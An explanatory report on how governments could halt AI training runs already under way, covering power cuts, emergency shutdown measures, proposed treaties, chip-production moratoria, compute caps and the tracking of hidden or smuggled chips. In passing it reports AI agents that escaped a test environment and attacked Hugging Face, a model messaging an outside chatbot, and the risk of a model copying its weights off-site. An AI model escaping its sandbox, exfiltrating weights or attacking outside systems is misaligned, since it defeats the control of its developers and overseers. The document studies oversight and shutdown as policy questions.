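Diesel would not last long at a large site. The example cluster and its supporting equipment draw about 40 megawatts. At a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, generators would burn about 240,000 litres a day, or eight large tanker loads. A government that cut the grid connection and blocked fuel deliveries could probably stop the run within days. If the site had its own gas turbines, the government would have to cut the gas supply or send officials inside. Cutting only part of the power would slow the run without stopping it.

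The authority to cut power usually comes from rules about keeping the grid stable. A Texas law of 2025, SB 6, requires utilities to be able to cut the supply to large new customers, including data centres, when the grid operator must shed demand to avoid a wider blackout. The same equipment would work in an AI emergency, but the law doesn't authorise that use. Utilities also have a reason to avoid abrupt cuts, because a sudden loss of demand can destabilise the grid. In July 2024 a power-line fault in Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power together, which removed around 1,500 megawatts of demand, and operators had to act to control the voltage.

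China has shut down computing before by cutting off its electricity. In June 2021 Sichuan province gave power companies about two days to stop supplying 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines. Many Chinese miners moved their machines abroad, and others kept working in secret. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that by September China again had about a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining. Training would be harder to hide because its chips must work together over a fast network, whereas mining machines can be scattered among small sites. But the owner of a cluster that lost power could still move the chips, or resume training elsewhere from a checkpoint.

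Disconnecting a site from the internet is much less effective. A run at one site could continue, although engineers elsewhere would lose remote access. A run spread over several sites would have to stop or be reorganized if it lost the network links between them.

Reinforcement learning can depend on outside websites and tools, but developers now have a reason to train without them. OpenAI barred internet access from its frontier training after the September incident, so cutting outside connections would presumably do little to those runs. In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act allows the president to close communications facilities during a war or threat of war, but that would be a poor way to stop a run that needs no outside connection.

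### Emergency shutdown

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, the 2025 paper that rated the readiness of various controls, has an appendix on emergencies such as an AI system acting on its own or carrying out a large cyberattack. Barnett and colleagues list four kinds of measure there:

- Investigators find out which hardware the system is running on, for example by tracing its IP address.
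- Cloud companies, banks and online job platforms check that their customers are real people, so that the system can't easily acquire computing power or money.
- Authorities shut down the hardware. If the system has spread to personal computers, the options worth studying include switching off parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and cyberweapons.
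- Operators of power grids, stock markets and supply chains install circuit breakers that keep failures from spreading.

Most of this is unnecessary for a training run on a known cluster. Barnett and colleagues consider it technically straightforward to shut down AI systems confined to data centres. It would be harder to stop a model that had copied its weights elsewhere during training, because ending the run would stop further training on that cluster but leave the copy working. The September incident involved messages to an outside chatbot, and none of the published accounts describes a copy of the model leaving OpenAI.

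An international agreement could give governments the authority and access they now lack. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, a council led by the United States and China would oversee AI development. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The treaty would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

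With inspectors already on site, a shutdown could take minutes after the order arrived. But the governments would first have to agree there was an emergency, and how quickly they could act would depend on who could give the order. Either Washington or Beijing could delay a shutdown if the council needed approval from both, but letting one government's inspectors act alone would also let that government shut down a rival's lawful work. Small clusters outside the system would pose little immediate threat under these limits, since 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

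The United States and China have not agreed to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. According to Condon, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, did agree in September 2026 to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, which is a much smaller commitment.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other without a treaty by threatening to sabotage any rival project that could produce a destabilising AI system. The main objection is that states may not be able to tell when a rival's training run has become dangerous enough to attack, so they could act too late or start a war over a mistaken judgement.

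## Does a pause on AI development have to reach existing chips?

A pause has to reach existing chips if its purpose is to stop training runs already under way. If the aim is only to delay much more powerful AI, stopping the production of new chips might be enough, depending on how fast algorithms improve and how much hardware exists when production stops.

Some of the people who want governments to be able to pause AI have proposed both approaches. Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute outlined a halt to chip production in July 2025. In November, with a fourth colleague, they proposed a treaty under which governments would find and monitor existing chips while factories went on making new ones.

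### Stopping only new chips

Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. They say that adding rules for existing chips and limits on algorithmic research would help but "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades".

Their main premise is that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet. In mid-2025 they cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. They also assume that near-term progress depends on this growth, and that governments can stop the growth because only a few dozen advanced factories make the chips.

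A moratorium is attractive because it's easy to check. A rival state only has to see that the chip factories are idle, which satellite images and electricity use can show, whereas inspectors enforcing a limit on training have to know what the chips in a data centre are computing. Barnett and colleagues suggest that one state could even impose a moratorium alone as a last resort. According to *Building the Pause Button*, a web page from the campaign group PauseAI, which advocates a pause, ASML's most advanced lithography machines already have remote kill switches.

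A complete shutdown would also stop production of phone processors, which some of the same factories make. If those production lines stayed open, inspectors would have to enter the factories to check what they were making. Barnett and colleagues rate such inspections as less ready than verifying that a factory has closed.

### Has the hardware already been built?

Most of the hardware in those forecasts doesn't exist yet. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so there were probably 11 or 12 million H100-equivalents in the middle of that year. A hundredfold increase from that level would bring the total to more than a billion. The 50 million or so that may exist by the end of 2026 would be about 4% of that.

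But 50 million is far more than anyone needs for a single run. The largest site that Epoch AI had recorded by March 2026, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, had 690,000 H100-equivalents. A moratorium would leave that site running, and at 40% utilisation it could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, four times the computation behind Grok 4.

Whether such a run would produce dangerous AI depends partly on the definition. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) defines dangerous AI broadly, as systems that could cause catastrophic harm, could substantially help to develop such systems, or could be modified to do either. In August 2026, Barnett still thought existing models did not meet this definition.

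But the margin may be small. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face used models trained on existing hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a legal limit on AI systems taking over their own improvement, which suggests that he takes the second kind of danger seriously. The premise that the necessary hardware doesn't exist was reasonable in 2025 but is much weaker now.

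The claim about decades depends on algorithms as well as chips. Suppose dangerous AI requires 100 times as much effective computing as developers have today. Without a moratorium, the stock of chips might keep growing 2.5-fold a year. With one, it would shrink by about 9% a year if chips failed at the rate in Meta's Llama 3 data. The waiting time is then:

years = ln(100) / ln(yearly change in chips × yearly gain from algorithms)

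| Yearly gain from algorithms | Wait without a moratorium | Wait with a moratorium | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | 11 months | 14 months | 3 months |
| 3-fold | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 2-fold | 2.9 years | 7.6 years | Nearly 5 years |
| 1.2-fold | 4.2 years | 50 years | 46 years |

The first two rows use the lowest and highest estimates of recent algorithmic progress that Barnett cites. At those rates, a moratorium would delay dangerous AI by a few months or years. The delay would last decades only if algorithms almost stopped improving.

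Having fewer chips for experiments would slow algorithmic research somewhat, but researchers would still have tens of millions. A ban on the most relevant research might slow progress enough, in which case the ban would be an essential part of the plan.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a moratorium's effectiveness depends on how soon governments adopt it. They describe another plan, called Last-minute Wake-up, for governments that act only after serious harm. Authorities would first deal with the emergency and then monitor AI chips worldwide or switch them off.

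### The proposed treaty, article by article

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. New chips may soon outnumber old ones, but 20,000 hidden chips can train the same model whether they make up 1% or 0.01% of the world's stock. Four articles of their draft treaty cover hardware and its use.

Article IV limits new training runs to 10^24 FLOP, and further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10^23 FLOP. A government that discovers a run in progress above the relevant limit must report it and halt it, and the run can resume only if the treaty's technical body approves. That body can also pause an approved run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities.

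Suppose the treaty took effect on day 45 of the 90-day run on 20,000 chips. The run would already have used about 30 times the permitted computation, so the developer would have to stop. If officials treated the latest checkpoint as an existing model, the developer could train it for another three and a half hours before reaching the lower limit.

Article V covers existing chips. Within 120 days, each government must locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, place it in a declared facility and submit a register of the chips. There is also a memory limit, and a single server with eight B200 chips exceeds both limits. Large data centres can stay where they are, and owners keep their chips. Owners of small clusters may have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction.

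A developer that ignored the ban on training could finish a secret 90-day run before the 120 days were up. But Scher and colleagues expect governments to find the largest data centres within days or weeks. They also suggest a faster schedule that would bring sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. The example cluster would then have to be under monitoring by day 40.

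Under Article VI, factories can keep making AI chips as long as monitors can track each one from fabrication to a declared facility. Members can normally sell chips to each other, but sales to countries outside the treaty are refused by default. Sales of chipmaking equipment need specific approval even between members, because a country could build up its own production and then withdraw. The treaty's council can also cap yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling.

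Article VII covers the use of chips in declared facilities. Inspectors can install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it produces the declared result. If they can't establish that the chips are doing only permitted work, the operator must switch them off, even if nobody has proved that the work is prohibited.

### Which parts of the Compute Pause Button touch a run in progress?

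Al Ramiah and colleagues combine controls on supply with controls on use in what they call a Compute Pause Button. They suggest 10^25 FLOP as a possible initial ceiling, which the example run would pass on its fifteenth day. Five of their eleven mechanisms could interrupt or slow a run in progress.

| Mechanism | Effect on a run in progress |
|---|---|
| Caps on total computation | Stop it at the limit, if the chips already have them |
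| Offline licensing | Stops it when licences expire |
| Fixed sets of linked chips | Slow it severely, if officials can impose them during the run |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) | Could enforce any of these limits, if already fitted |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Could end it on rented chips |
| Model locking | None on the training, but restricts use of the finished model |
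| Chain-of-custody records for chips | None directly, but help officials find the cluster |
| Registry of chip production and sales | None directly, but helps officials trace the owner |
| Monitoring of chipmaking equipment and components | None |
| Production quotas | Limit replacements and planned additions |
| Export controls | Limit replacements and planned additions |

FlexHEGs are the most ambitious of these. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor that monitors it. These processors would attach a signed receipt to intermediate results, recording how much computation had gone into them. By adding up the receipts, the system could limit the total computation used for one model across any number of chips, which an ordinary cap on each chip can't do.

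The design still needs years of research. Engineers might be able to add the enclosures to existing chips, but they would have to take the cluster out of service to do it.

Model locking would encrypt the weights during training so they would work only on approved chips unless an oversight body released a key. A developer might then have less reason to finish a run, although it could still use the model internally.

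PauseAI asks governments to list the companies and data centres that already have AI chips, contact them, and later get them to install firmware that requires a licence. Its proposed pause therefore covers existing chips, though most of its page is about factories and suppliers.

### Tracking new chips and old ones

Barnett concludes that tracking newly made chips is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. New chips come from a few factories, where monitors could record each one before it leaves. Sold chips may have passed through several resellers, and governments may refuse to let foreigners count the chips in military data centres.

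Ownership of AI chips is still quite concentrated, which would make it easier for a pause to reach existing chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that the owners of 15.7 million out of 20.2 million H100-equivalents are known. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. They think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

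A government can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI's public catalogue of the largest data centres covers only 15% of the total. A government could locate many more chips by requiring owners to report where they are.

The largest runs in progress are probably the easiest to locate, because a site with 100,000 chips draws about 200 megawatts and its owner has often announced it. Hidden chips matter more after a pause begins, when somebody could use them to start a secret run or continue an old one from a checkpoint.

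Controlling the production of new chips makes the search for old ones more manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored facility, governments have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. A moratorium would have the same benefit.

### How small a cluster can governments find?

Koopmanschap and Barten think the part of a treaty that covers hidden clusters is the most likely to become unenforceable as dangerous AI requires less computing. They focus on cooling equipment because it distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in a satellite image.

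A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one.

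Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but it could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and smaller loads are common. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents whose owners are actively hiding them. Their estimates come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

These sizes matter because the proposals set very different limits on training. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, two other plans for preventing superintelligence that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, prohibit only runs above 10^27 FLOP. The table assumes 40% utilisation.

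| Limit on a run | Proposal | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Would satellites reveal the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | About 320 | Probably not |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | About 3,200 | Not reliably |
| 10^27 FLOP | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | About 320,000 | Yes |

The strictest limit is therefore the hardest to enforce against hidden clusters. Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, inspections and whistleblowers to find small sites. They concede that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

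Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. If they improve threefold annually, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. Training that now needs a cluster large enough for satellites to find could then be done on a much smaller one that they would probably miss. This is one of the main reasons Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research.

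### Smuggled chips

Some existing chips are missing from the records that a register would start with. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, around a third of the country's total. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000.

Trade figures provide further evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. Nanos and colleagues attribute part of such gaps to accounting, since China records the country where goods were made and Taiwan records the country it ships them to. But they calculate that servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian data cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is far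 too much for ordinary servers.

The median estimate is 660,000 chips, enough for 33 clusters of 20,000, or for about 2,000 clusters that could each break the treaty's main limit within 90 days. A moratorium's only effect on these chips would be to make them more valuable.

The Chinese government may be able to find chips that American officials can't trace. Many are probably in commercial data centres that Chinese inspectors could visit. If China joined a treaty, the harder problem might be convincing the United States that China had declared every chip it found.

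Scher and colleagues propose monitoring repair shops and smuggling networks, protecting whistleblowers and paying owners to hand over their chips, including broken ones. An amnesty would probably also help, because anyone who registered a smuggled chip might be confessing to a crime under US export rules.

### Objections to pausing through hardware

The most obvious objection is that a moratorium would leave less computing power for useful work. If the stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would go from 50 million H100-equivalents to 125 million during 2027. A moratorium would prevent nearly all of that growth. Much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top AI developers, according to Epoch AI, so the losses would extend to many companies that have never trained a frontier model.

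Scher and colleagues considered a ban on production for their treaty but decided against it for this reason. They also considered destroying existing chips, after which a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild its computing infrastructure. They weren't convinced that this extra time would justify destroying the chips.

Their choice leaves governments very little time to react. If a country expelled its inspectors, a site with 690,000 H100-equivalents could pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and match the computation used to train Grok 4 in three weeks. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that monitoring and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough to stop a violator. But governments would have to decide on sanctions or sabotage within days, which they rarely do.

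Critics also worry about concentration of power. The treaty would gather chips in fewer places, allow officials to track AI researchers, and give the United States and China a veto over major decisions. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency to prevent abuse. Their reply is convincing only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone else would be accepting certain intrusions to guard against a danger they doubt.

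A moratorium would need much less surveillance of researchers and data centres, but it would favour whoever already had chips. The five companies with 71% of the computing power would keep it, while newcomers could only rent or buy second-hand. To keep chips easy to track, Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases and encouraging them to use the cloud, which would also favour the largest companies by making small buyers more dependent on them.

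Buyers may also hurry to get chips before a ban. Barnett warns that governments could stockpile them to keep an unmonitored capability. Factories add about 10 million H100-equivalents a quarter, so six months' notice would let them produce at least 20 million more. Chipmakers already struggle to get enough memory, so a rush would probably change who got the chips more than how many existed. That could still be dangerous if more went to buyers who planned to hide them. Governments could reduce the risk by registering sales before they began negotiating and by halting production without notice.

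Developers would also have a reason to hurry, because the treaty would let people keep using models trained before it took effect, but nobody could train a replacement of the same size. If governments took four months to bring the treaty into force after signing it, a developer could start and finish a 90-day run in between. To prevent this, governments would have to freeze large runs on the day they signed.

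A late halt may also leave a dangerous model behind. Barnett points out that developers save many checkpoints during training and hold copies of the weights on many chips. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If a half-trained model were already dangerous, governments would have to control even small clusters that could run it, which neither the moratorium nor the treaty's limits on training would achieve.
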